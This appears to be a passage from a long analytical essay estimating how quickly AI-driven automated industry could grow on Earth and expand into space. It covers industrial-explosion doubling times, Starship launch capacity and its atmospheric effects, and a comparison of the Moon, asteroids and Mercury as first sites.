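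We can't tell from flight dates alone how much of the time went to thinking and how much to physical work, but the shortest gap is a clue. It was the 37 days between the fifth and sixth flights, when the fifth had gone well and SpaceX had already built the vehicle for the sixth. If all ten gaps had been that short, the campaign would have taken 370 days, or 41% of the actual time.

The true share of physical work could be higher or lower. AI could have done some of the analysis in those 37 days faster, while some of the longer gaps were spent on concrete and steel work. The flights also followed years of design, when thinking presumably took a larger share of the time. A physical share of 30% looks plausible for a whole programme but is probably too low for the flight-testing phase.

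### Fewer and shorter tests

Testing time is the number of test rounds multiplied by the length of each, and AI could reduce both. Better simulation would catch some faults before anyone built anything. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 after the software rejected a correct altitude reading as the craft passed over a crater rim. ispace had changed the landing site late in development and had not simulated the new approach well enough. More simulated landings would have cost little and might well have saved the mission.

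Other faults only show up in flight. SpaceX traced the loss of Starship's upper stage in January 2025 to vibration several times stronger than in ground tests. Simulations depend on measurements, and some of those have to come from the flights that engineers hope to avoid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* partly answers this problem by arguing that abundant AI labour would design each experiment far more carefully and get much more out of the data. A programme could then learn as much from fewer flights.

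Parallel prototypes help engineers choose between designs, because they can test twenty cutting heads on twenty drills in the time it takes to test one. Parallel testing helps less with wear, since running twenty pumps for a year shows how many fail in the first year but little about how many will fail in the fifth. An uncrewed programme could skip part of that wait by launching early, sending plenty of spares and learning from the breakdowns. This would move some of the testing time into the later stages, when replacement parts have to come from Earth.

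Suppose the three years of testing in the example consist of twelve rounds, each lasting three months, which is about the average for Starship. If simulation and parallel prototypes removed half the rounds, and each remaining round took 37 days, testing would last about seven months. If thinking were also ten times as fast, the whole programme would take about 16 months.

An off-world factory may be a much bigger job than that. If people would need thirty years for it, with the same split between thinking and testing, then thinking ten times faster cuts the total to about eleven years if testing continues at its old pace, and to about four if testing takes fewer, shorter rounds. So one to eleven years is a reasonable first range for the development term, though nobody knows how long people would take without AI.

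Takeoff speed affects this range less than one might expect. In the thirty-year case, making thinking a hundred times as fast instead of ten times saves less than two years. A slow takeoff, in which thinking stayed only three times as fast throughout, would add about five years. The pace of testing, which depends on how quickly factories on Earth can build prototypes, makes a difference of about seven years.

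## How fast automated industry could grow on Earth, and when it would turn to space

The factories that build the prototypes would also have to build the rockets and the seed. The number of such factories a few years after transformative AI arrives depends mainly on whether robots can build more robots and factories without human labour. If they can, physical production could grow far faster than it ever has, in what researchers call an industrial explosion.

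### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, good robots are still scarce, so AI directs people instead. Workers carry phones or other sensors so that AI can watch and coach them. Forethought estimates that this could double what each worker produces, triple output by making firms as well run as the best ones, and double it again as people from desk jobs take up manual work. It rounds the combined increase to tenfold.

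The factor of three is the gap between top firms and average ones, but part of that gap may come from advantages that coaching can't copy, such as a good location or high prices. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) allows for much less. Within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder treats only about a third of the spread between plants as removable by AI. Doubling the number of manual workers also won't double output unless they have machines to work with. A tenfold increase therefore looks too high, and this stage has no counterpart off Earth because there are no workers there to coach.

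In the second stage, robots replace the workers. One of Forethought's two estimates of the doubling time is based on American manufacturers, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machinery. If they had put all of that added value into new buildings and machinery, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Running day and night under better management could cut the doubling time to a year or less.

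The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 to build and does $240,000 of work a year, because it works three shifts at the pace of a very good worker. It would pay for itself in five months. But the number of robots could double in five months only if new factories were built in weeks and earned back their cost in months instead of ten years. Forethought therefore lengthens the doubling time to one to two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would do the engineering cheaply. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

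The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build almost anything. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. A fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks, so Forethought takes a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit for machines. The comparison is loose, because fruit flies live on food that other organisms have made and don't have to produce furnaces or computer chips.

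Forethought uses experience curves, which show how costs fall as total production rises, to argue that industry could reach such speeds before it runs out of room on Earth. It extends these curves over a billionfold increase in the number of robots. The cautious version gives a doubling time of a few days, the middle one a few hours, and the aggressive one less than a second. No factory will double in less than a second, so the aggressive curve must stop holding somewhere in that range, and the other two could as well.

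Only the second stage gives a doubling time solid enough to plan with, and Binder has tested it with much better data.

### A growth rate from the input-output tables

Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom. The latest tables built from the answers cover 2017 and show what each of 402 industries bought from the others, such as how much ore, electricity and machining went into aluminium and how much aluminium went into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. Binder recounts that Wassily Leontief developed this kind of analysis in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

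Binder uses the tables to calculate how fast the whole set of industries could copy itself. Suppose there is only one industry, and it needs 75 cents' worth of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year. Each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of equipment, which leaves 45 cents. If all of that becomes new equipment, the stock of equipment grows at a rate of 45 ÷ 75, or 0.6 a year, and doubles in about 14 months.

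With many industries, the same balance has to hold for every good at once:

output = materials used up + equipment worn out + growth rate × equipment in use

If the growth rate is set too high, the economy runs short of something, such as machine tools. John von Neumann showed how to find the highest rate at which nothing runs short, along with the mix of industries that can sustain it. Binder applied this method to the 398 industries that fit it, at first with household consumption set to zero.

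Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories would have nobody to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Once robots can do the work, factories can produce workers too. Binder adds two industries to the tables, one making robot bodies at $30,000 each and one selling computing, and has the other industries pay for both instead of paying wages.

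| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining that needs twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment, 6 months for buildings | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Each row adds to the one above, and all of them assume that factories run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. The price of robots has little effect. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the figure in the second row would rise only to about a year and a half. How much people choose to consume rather than reinvest matters more than anything else in the table, and it can't be determined from engineering alone. Rival states, for example, might reinvest nearly everything.

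Energy is the other large influence on the growth rate. Quadrupling the economy with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. If all power comes from solar panels and batteries at the costs expected for 2030, the growth rate falls to 0.45 a year, a doubling time of about a year and a half. Construction delays bring that closer to two years. This estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. So two years may be optimistic for a solar economy that still builds its panels and batteries the way manufacturers do now.

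Other changes would speed up growth. In the third part of the series, Binder removes the offices and other facilities that exist only for human workers, builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and lets each industry choose between production methods from 1947 to 2017. Older methods are often better once robots have made labour cheap. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used many more workers and much less machinery per tonne. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. At that speed, construction delays start to become the main limit on growth, as the five-year lag was in the Mercury calculation, and better methods bring smaller and smaller gains.

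Binder is more confident about some of these savings than others. One to two years, with some output going to consumption at the upper end, is a fair summary of what present technology would allow if robots did all the work.

### Why the first doubling is slow

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if it has the right mix of industries, and no country has that mix now. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output, compared with about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Metals would have to rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%. The economy has to build up these industries before it can build much else.

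In the second part of the series, Binder models this change year by year while holding living standards at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors to double, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment for each unit of output. They take 4.3 years if factories keep their present hours and new equipment starts work at once. Running factories around the clock cuts this to 2.4 years, but an average construction delay of six months, with half of all output invested, brings it back to 4.3. The second doubling then takes another 2.3 years. With a one-year delay and 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

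Taking apart existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at best. Most are in use, and many are houses, which have few parts useful for building a factory.

Robots would not be the bottleneck in this model, because Earth's factories could easily spare the machinery for a first off-world plant within about four years of full automation. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. At 60 kilograms each, 20 million robots weigh 1.2 million tonnes, more than a hundred times the 10,000-tonne seed used as an example earlier.

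The model starts on the day machines can do every job and assumes the economy hasn't prepared for it. In practice, investors would probably begin building robots and machine tools before then, which would shorten the first doubling. But the first automated building sites would be slow while people learned to run them.

### Objections to yearly doubling

Many people doubt that machines will be able to do every physical job soon after AI can do most cognitive work. In the discussion described in the first section, Lee gave the example of Starship, a company unrelated to the rocket, whose small robots deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. The robots seemed to work well when Lee saw them six years earlier, but they still aren't everywhere, even though the company has grown a lot since. Lee suspects that repairs and the people needed to look after the robots keep profits low. Waymo's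 driverless cars also work, but they will still take years to replace most taxis.

Lee's broader worry is reliability, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out motor isn't worth buying, however good its software. Cotra replied that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, which would make AI progress the more important trend to track. Binder agrees with Cotra, noting that people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the late 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to perform surgery. This is good evidence that robot hardware can be strong and precise, but weaker evidence that it can be durable, since a surgical robot doesn't have to work around the clock in a quarry.

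Some knowledge may also be hard to pass on. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the textbooks behind, it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating it would be so profitable, and that more capable AI would also learn faster by trial and error.

Economists' general objection to forecasts of rapid growth is that weak links limit output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which different tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Even when machines do most tasks, the ones left to people hold back total output, so they find that growth accelerates remarkably slowly. They describe the calculation as preliminary.

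Binder has two replies. One is that many of the hardest tasks, such as looking after children, aren't needed to make more machines. The other is that workers freed from automated jobs can do the jobs that remain. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. Those doublings would take nine or ten years on Binder's build-out path, which gives engineers a long time to automate the rest.

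The second reply works if people can move to wherever the remaining jobs are. Lee's example is a mine in Chile, where somebody has to be on site to do the 1% of the work that the robots can't. A mining company can arrange this on Earth, but it can't easily bring in redundant office workers to a mine on an asteroid. The last few tasks to be automated may therefore delay industry in space much more than on Earth.

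Chip production may also limit growth. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the hardest part of the expansion, because chip-making is so complicated and its equipment has such long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, so the economy could build more chip plants, but acknowledged not having studied the question in detail. The reader wasn't persuaded that money could make up for the long lead times.

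Firms also take time to adopt technology that already works, and five years of slow adoption would add five years to the interval between the AI's arrival and space industry. Binder calls a delay of a few years a rounding error, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or in 2050. That is fair for predicting the calendar year of an industrial explosion, but the interval to space industry starts when the AI arrives.

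Regulation could slow growth without stopping it. Binder argues that a ban would have to cover almost every country, because any country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Ordinary permits are a more likely obstacle, and Binder's tables show roughly how much they would slow growth. If the average delay before a new building becomes useful rose from six months to two years, the doubling time would increase from about 1.05 years to 1.4. Over eight doublings, this would add only about three years.

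Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thinks the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables give a good estimate of how fast automated industry could grow but don't estimate when robots will be able to run a mine by themselves. If Lee is right that it takes 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to a large robot workforce, that wait would be longer than the first several doublings combined.

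### How much room Earth has

An industry that can double every year or two on Earth has little reason to go to the Moon while it still has room to grow. Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the land on Earth would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, assuming they average 40 watts per square metre over day and night. That is about 333 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now, or 8.4 doublings.

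The table gives years after full automation, assuming that the first doubling takes four years and the second takes two, as in Binder's build-out, and that the doubling time is constant after that.

| World power (terawatts) | Land under panels | Doublings from today | Years, if later doublings take 1.2 years | Years, if they take 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 5.8 | 11 | 14 |
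| 6,000 | 100% | 8.4 | 14 | 19 |

Two years is the better figure for the last row, because that economy would run on sunlight. Solar panels floating on the oceans could add nearly two more doublings if they could survive there.

People won't cover all their farms, forests and cities with panels. Even 1,000 terawatts would need 25 million square kilometres, about the area of North America. But the exact limit has a fairly small effect on when industry would run out of land. If only a tenth of the land were available, industry would fill it about three doublings, or four to seven years, earlier.

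Nuclear power needs much less land than solar, but it adds heat to the planet. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so an extra 6,000 terawatts from reactors would add 5% and warm the planet by roughly 3°C, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice. Solar panels mostly avoid this because they use sunlight that would have reached Earth anyway, although dark panels on pale desert absorb more of it than the bare ground would.

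Materials set softer limits. For the thin, short-lived panels in Binder's design, today's reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, and those of tin at close to 1,000. But seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other panel designs could avoid caesium. Copper would become a serious problem only once panels covered most of the land.

Industry might run out of demand before it runs out of land. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. On the build-out path, industry could reach ten times today's output after about eight years, while using only a few per cent of the land. Cheap production would create new wants, such as custom-built mansions. But a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day, and the best answer anyone gave was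 that governments might be in an arms race, or trying to remake the world to suit an ideology. If so, industry would grow far beyond what people want to consume for largely the same reasons that it would go into space.

### What would bring the move forward

Someone who wanted only to have as much industry as possible in space by some distant date would still start by building on Earth. Industry that doubled every year on Earth would grow 64-fold in six years. If early lunar industry doubled every two years, machines sent to the Moon would multiply only eightfold in the same time. It would therefore be better to delay the move to space until growth on Earth had slowed to a rate that off-world industry could match.

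That could happen long before the land is full. Permits, local opposition and a shortage of good sites would slow growth at home, and in a country with strict planning rules they might do so after two or three doublings. Large countries would also reach their limits before the world does. China uses about 5 terawatts, and covering its entire territory with solar panels would supply about 375, which allows only a little more than six doublings. A government that wanted more growth after that would have to buy foreign land, seize it, or expand industry into space.

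The argument for waiting is weaker for a small first project. A seed of 10,000 tonnes would be a tiny share of what Earth's factories could make by the fourth year, so sending it early would barely slow growth on Earth. The operators would also start learning how their machines cope with dust and vacuum years before they needed to know. Rockets would limit such a project more than factories would.

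Computing could give companies a commercial reason to move into space even sooner. Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would match the total cost of those on Earth if launch prices fell to about $100 per kilogram, from roughly $1,500 today. Power alone would be cheaper in orbit than from off-grid solar on Earth at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram. Forethought doesn't expect a meaningful share of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030, but finds it credible that much of the new capacity built during the 2030s will go there.

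This forecast assumes that transformative AI does not arrive. If it did, demand for computing would probably rise sharply, but robots would also make it cheaper to build power stations and data centres on the ground, so orbit's share could rise or fall. Satellites made on Earth would not count as off-world industry, but launching them would fund a large fleet of rockets and create customers in orbit. Those customers might one day buy panels and metal from the Moon if that cost less than launching them from Earth.

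Rivalry is probably the strongest reason to leave Earth early, because it doesn't depend on costs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab off-world resources among the challenges that fast AI progress would bring. A state that thought the first arrival would keep the best sites might send a seed years before it made economic sense, and its rivals might follow for fear of being shut out. A state that was far enough ahead might not hurry, since it could win the contest on Earth.

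The build-up on Earth could therefore take about four years from full automation if someone sends a seed to space as soon as robots are plentiful, or 7 to 19 years if everyone waits until growth on Earth runs into limits. If robots roll out as slowly as Lee expects, either figure would be a decade or more longer, counting from transformative AI. Without that slow rollout, the build-up might not delay an early mover, because its engineers could design and test the off-world plant during the same four years.

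## How much mass can be launched from Earth

SpaceX put more than 2,200 tonnes into orbit in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that's not a problem* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts the company's share of all mass launched to orbit above 80% in every year since 2023, so the whole world probably launched about 2,700 tonnes that year.

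SpaceX aims to launch a million tonnes of satellites a year, about 370 times as much. This is a useful test case because launching at that rate would strain nearly everything a launch industry depends on, from factories to the ozone layer.

### Starship in late 2026

Only Starship is close to being able to carry that much. It has a booster and an upper stage, called the ship, and SpaceX intends to catch and refly both. The ship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on the programme's 14th flight. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the ship's six shut down early, and SpaceX cut the mission from ten hours to about three, as Boyle reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (2026).

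The next flight, on 13 November, went better. The ship released 26 satellites, circled Earth 14 times and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it in a pair of mechanical arms. SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, reports that the booster changed course because its onboard system had detected a fuel-system alarm. SpaceX has still never recovered both stages from one flight. It has caught only three boosters, all older ones, and reflown two of them, as David (2026) notes in *Starship Flight 15*.

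The Space Review puts the current Starship's payload at up to 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit. Forethought expects 150 tonnes from a fully reusable Starship, and SpaceX has mentioned 200 tonnes for a later version. These are design figures, and the prospectus defines payload capacity as a theoretical number from simulations. If the new satellites weigh about two tonnes each, the two orbital flights each carried roughly 50 tonnes.

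Starship's flight rate has to grow much more than its payload. Starship flew four times in the first eleven months of 2026. In September Musk wrote that it was two to three years away from hourly flights, which would be nearly 8,800 a year. Reaching that rate from four a year would take 11 doublings, or one every 9 to 14 weeks on Musk's timeline. SpaceX's Falcon rockets went from about 25 launches in 2020 to 165 in 2025, doubling every 22 months. At that pace, Starship would take about twenty years to reach hourly flights. Forethought's slower scenario, which assumes no transformative AI, has 18 ships making about 1,100 flights in 2031.

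Launch cost depends mostly on how many times each vehicle flies. Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build, two-thirds of it for the booster.

| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | $19 |

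Launch costs can't fall below about $13 per kilogram, the cost of propellant and ground operations. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX projects a 99% fall in the cost to orbit. That would lower the cost from roughly $1,500 per kilogram today to about $15, barely above the minimum, and would require every vehicle to fly well over a hundred times. SpaceX has reused its most-used Falcon booster 33 times. Prices may not fall as much as costs, since a company with so few competitors can charge customers far more than it spends.

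China has nothing comparable in service. Its Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tonnes and reuse some of its hardware, is unlikely to fly before 2030. The Long March 10 would carry 70 tonnes, and its developers are still exploring reuse. In June 2026, Jones, Arredondo and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, listed both rockets as not yet flown. The enlarged New Glenn, from the American company Blue Origin, would also carry 70 tonnes and reuse only its first stage.

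### Rockets and pads

At 100 tonnes a flight, launching a million tonnes a year takes 10,000 flights, or one every 53 minutes. The fleet could be small. SpaceX would need 28 ships if each flew daily, or about 165 if each flew every six days.

Wear has a larger effect on how much the factories must build. If ships and boosters last 25 flights, SpaceX has to build 400 of each a year, along with 15,600 engines. That many ships is slightly above its eventual goal of one Starship a day. Boeing already builds about 40 of its 737 airliners a month, so even human workers could probably run factories on this scale.

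With abundant robot labour, the number of vehicles would no longer limit how much could be launched. Robots could even build a new ship for every flight. An empty ship weighs perhaps 150 tonnes, so 10,000 of them would take 1.5 million tonnes of steel, less than 0.1% of what the world makes in a year.

Launch pads are currently a tighter limit. *SCRUBBED* (Colvin, Kim and Rao, 2026), a study for an American space industry group, found that US licences granted or pending would allow about 145 launches a year of rockets that carry 100 tonnes. Those rockets could carry 14,500 tonnes in total, more than five times what the world launched in 2025. Ten thousand flights a year would be nearly 70 times the number those licences would allow. For that many flights, SpaceX would need 28 pads if each launched once a day, or about 190 if each launched once a week. It has two in Texas and is preparing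 others in Florida and Louisiana.

Robots could build launch pads quickly, but the empty coastline available for them is limited. A fuelled Starship could explode with enormous force, so everyone nearby has to leave before a launch. Colvin and colleagues think that better analysis of how methane and oxygen explode could shrink the evacuation zones, and a spaceport staffed by robots would have fewer people to evacuate. Inland sites face rules on flying over people. Platforms at sea would avoid most of these conflicts, and cheap labour would make them much easier to build.

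The satellites that companies have already proposed could fill most of the 10,000 flights. Companies have applied to the US communications regulator for more than a million data-centre satellites, which Colvin and colleagues estimate would take roughly 2,000 to 6,800 launches a year, depending on how heavy the satellites are. These applications are a poor guide to how many launches companies will buy, as Colvin and colleagues acknowledge, because operators tend to be optimistic and may be trying to impress investors.

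### Methane and oxygen

Each Starship flight burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant. The engines use roughly 3.6 kilograms of oxygen for every kilogram of methane, so a flight needs about 980 tonnes of methane and 3,520 tonnes of oxygen. Ten thousand flights a year would burn 9.8 million tonnes of methane and 35 million tonnes of oxygen.

The world produces about 3 billion tonnes of natural gas a year, which is mostly methane, and the rockets would use about a third of 1% of it. Oxygen would require more new production capacity. Steelmakers use about 100 million tonnes of oxygen a year to convert around 1.3 billion tonnes of iron into steel, at about 75 kilograms per tonne of iron. The rockets would need about a third of that amount. Separating and chilling the rockets' oxygen would take about 2 gigawatts of electricity, the output of two large nuclear reactors, assuming 500 kilowatt-hours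 per tonne.

Robots could build the extra plants, as well as pipelines to replace the about 200 lorry loads that each flight would otherwise need. Methane would become scarce only at about a hundred times this launch rate, when the rockets would burn a third of the world's natural gas production.

### Closed skies and failed flights

Authorities close airspace and sea lanes around a launch in case the rocket fails. If ten sites shared the flights equally, and each launch and each returning ship closed the area for an hour, the area around each site would be closed for 2,000 hours a year, nearly a quarter of the time.

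Colvin and colleagues suggest tracking rockets in real time and rerouting aircraft only when one fails. That would work well if failures were rare. Falcon's success rate is above 99%, which is excellent for a rocket, but at 99% a programme of 10,000 flights a year would have about two failures a week. At 99.99% it would have one a year. Robot labour doesn't remove this limit on launches, though more careful manufacture and inspection would presumably raise it. Showing with 95% confidence that a rocket is 99.99% reliable would take about 30,000 consecutive flights without a failure, or three years of launches at this rate.

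### Damage to the upper atmosphere

Labour doesn't change how rocket exhaust affects the ozone layer either. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell et al., 2025) modelled 2,040 launches a year and found that average ozone fell by 0.29% over most of the world, and by 3.9% over Antarctica in spring. The ozone layer is still about 2% thinner than it was before refrigerants and aerosol cans began to damage it.

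Much of the ozone damage in the model comes from chlorine in solid rocket fuel, which Starship doesn't use. Starship's exhaust is mostly water vapour and carbon dioxide, with an uncertain amount of soot. Multiplying the model's ozone loss by 45 would therefore be wrong, even though the test case has five times as many launches and each Starship burns about nine times as much propellant as a Falcon 9.

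Soot could be a bigger problem. *The Climate and Ozone Impacts of Black Carbon Emissions From Global Rocket Launches* (Maloney et al., 2022) found that emitting 10,000 tonnes of soot a year would warm parts of the stratosphere by as much as 1.5°C and reduce ozone in the northern hemisphere. Methane burns more cleanly than the kerosene used in most of today's rockets, but there are few good measurements of soot from large methane engines in flight. If half the propellant burned in the stratosphere or above and produced one gram of soot per kilogram, 10,000 flights a year would emit 22,500 tonnes there, more than twice the amount in the study.

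For water vapour, a closer comparison is *Global atmospheric response to emissions from a proposed reusable space launch system* (Larson et al., 2017), which modelled 100,000 flights a year by a hydrogen-fuelled spaceplane much smaller than Starship. In the model, water vapour rose by about 10% in the stratosphere and doubled in the layer above. Ozone fell by 0.5% on average and by more than 2% near the poles, partly because returning vehicles heat the air enough to make nitrogen oxides. Ten thousand Starship flights would produce about 22 million tonnes of water, some of it at low altitude, so the amount reaching the upper atmosphere would be of the same order of magnitude as in that study.

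An ozone loss of around half a per cent would matter to public health and to the treaties that protect the ozone layer, but it would limit launches only if governments restricted them. The case for restrictions would be much stronger at ten million tonnes a year, or with sooty engines.

Satellites do further damage when they burn up. *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry in the Era of Mega-Constellations* (Ferreira et al., 2024) estimates that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminium oxide. At that proportion, a million tonnes of satellites re-entering each year would leave 120,000 tonnes. Maloney and colleagues (2025) modelled 10,000 tonnes of aluminium oxide a year and found warming of up to about 1.5°C in parts of the upper atmosphere. Cargo sent to the Moon avoids this problem if the ships come back whole. Robot factories could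 easily build a new ship for every flight, but throwing the old ones away would drop 1.5 million tonnes of steel into the atmosphere each year.

### Crowding in low orbit

SpaceX's Starlink network already has more than 11,000 satellites. With the proposed data centres included, Colvin and colleagues' largest scenario adds about 230,000 a year. With that many satellites in orbit, a collision could scatter debris that causes further collisions. Robots could help only by removing dead satellites quickly.

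Cargo for an off-world factory takes up much less room in Earth orbit because it soon leaves. If each ship spent a week in orbit, 10,000 flights a year would put about 190 ships there at any one time. These ships would still have to pass through debris from other operators' accidents.

### Launch without rockets

Several proposed systems would avoid burning most of the propellant. Engineers rate new technology on a readiness scale from 1 (principle observed) to 9 (proven in operation), and none of these systems is near the top. SpinLaunch, an American company, threw ten test vehicles from a one-third-size centrifuge in 2021 and 2022, at far below orbital speed. Those tests might put its system at 4 or 5. Its cargo would have to survive about 10,000 times the force of gravity, which might be possible for steel bars or propellant, but for few assembled machines. An electromagnetic track on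 Earth would have to push its cargo through thick air at very high speed, a problem that wouldn't arise on the Moon. A space elevator would rate about 2, because nobody can make a cable that is long and strong enough.

### From low orbit to the Moon

A ship arrives in low orbit with its tanks almost empty, so tankers have to refill them before it can go to the Moon. Suppose the ship weighs 150 tonnes and carries 100 tonnes of cargo. Landing those 250 tonnes on the Moon requires starting with about five times that mass in low orbit, so the ship needs roughly 1,000 tonnes of propellant, or ten tanker loads.

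Colvin and colleagues allow about 15 tanker flights for the Starship lander that SpaceX is building for NASA's astronauts, which also has to take off again and loses some propellant to boil-off while it waits. Each 100 tonnes of lunar cargo therefore takes 11 to 16 flights, including the ship's own, so launching a million tonnes to low orbit would deliver 62,500 to 91,000 tonnes of cargo to the Moon. The current Starship has docking ports for refuelling, but none of its 15 test flights has moved propellant from one ship to another.

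One-way landers would also leave their hulls behind, and each would be 150 tonnes of good steel for a factory that could cut it up. Without counting that steel, and at 16 flights per landing, a seed would take this long to deliver:

| Flights a year | Cargo landed a year | 1,000-tonne seed | 10,000-tonne seed | 100,000-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 (current US licences and applications) | 900 tonnes | 13 months | 11 years | 110 years |
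| 2,000 (lower estimate for orbital data centres) | 12,500 tonnes | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 (a million tonnes to low orbit) | 62,500 tonnes | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |

Estimates of the seed's mass run from hundreds to tens of thousands of tonnes. American companies have already sought permission for enough launches to carry the smaller seeds, if Starship performs as planned and other customers give up their places. A 10,000-tonne seed would take 1,600 flights, far more than today's rockets can manage. But this is less than a sixth of a year's launches in the test case, so the atmospheric damage would be small and brief.

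If the industry keeps importing parts, launch limits matter more after the seed has landed. Suppose a lunar industry doubles every two years, delivers 10 watts per kilogram of equipment and imports 1% of its mass. Even with 10,000 flights a year, it could build only about 6 million tonnes of new equipment annually. It could therefore keep doubling every two years only until it reached about 180 gigawatts, less than 1% of line C (20 terawatts).

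To keep doubling until it reached line C, the industry would have to build about a billion tonnes of equipment in the last two years. Rockets could land 125,000 tonnes in that time, or 1/8,000 of that mass, so the industry's closure would have to be almost 99.99%.

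## Choosing the first site: the Moon, near-Earth asteroids or Mercury

An industry that needs 99.99% closure has to find nearly every element it uses in the ground at its site, so the choice of site matters as much as the number of rockets. There are three main candidates. The Moon is close and familiar. Near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits come close to Earth's, are easy to leave and sometimes easy to reach. Mercury has much stronger sunlight and an enormous amount of rock.

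| | Moon | Near-Earth asteroids | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-v to arrive from low Earth orbit | About 6 km/s | 4–6 km/s for the easiest | About 16 km/s on a direct flight |
| Delta-v to ship material out | 2.4 km/s to escape | Under 1 km/s to Earth's neighbourhood, from the best | 4.3 km/s to escape |
| Sunlight per square metre | 1,361 W, with two-week nights | Similar, with no long nights | About 9,100 W, with 88-day nights |
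| Gravity (Earth = 1) | 0.17 | Under 0.00001 on a body 500 m across | 0.38 |
| Accessible mass | 60 trillion tonnes in the top metre | 73 million tonnes in Bennu, 6.7 trillion in Eros | 120 trillion tonnes in the top metre |
| Known composition | Oxygen, silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium | Stone, metal, or rock with carbon and water | Oxygen, silicon, magnesium, sulphur, measured only from orbit |
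| Scarce elements | Carbon, nitrogen, hydrogen | Depends on the type of asteroid | Iron and titanium near the surface |
| Past landings | Six crews, more than twenty robots | A few sampling craft | None, apart from a deliberate crash in 2015 |

### The Moon

Astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, and orbiters have mapped the whole surface. Oxygen makes up more than 40% of the soil by weight. Together with the soil's metals and silicon, it can supply the material for glass, structural parts, solar cells and the heavier part of rocket propellant. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose starting on the Moon and spreading from there to the asteroid belt.

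National space programmes are also targeting the Moon. NASA has announced up to $10 billion in contracts for a base it wants by 2032 (Dinner, 2026, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*). China's Chang'e-7 probe is meant to survey the environment and resources of the south pole (Xinhua, 2026, *Carrier rocket for China's Chang'e-7 lunar probe arrives at launch site*). These are steps towards research bases rather than factories, but they will show how landers and power systems perform in lunar conditions.

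Carbon is the Moon's main shortage. Dry lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of it. If carbon in steel, plastics and lubricants made up 1% of an industry's mass, 10,000 tonnes of equipment would need 100 tonnes of carbon. Extracting that much would require processing a million tonnes of dry soil, even with perfect recovery.

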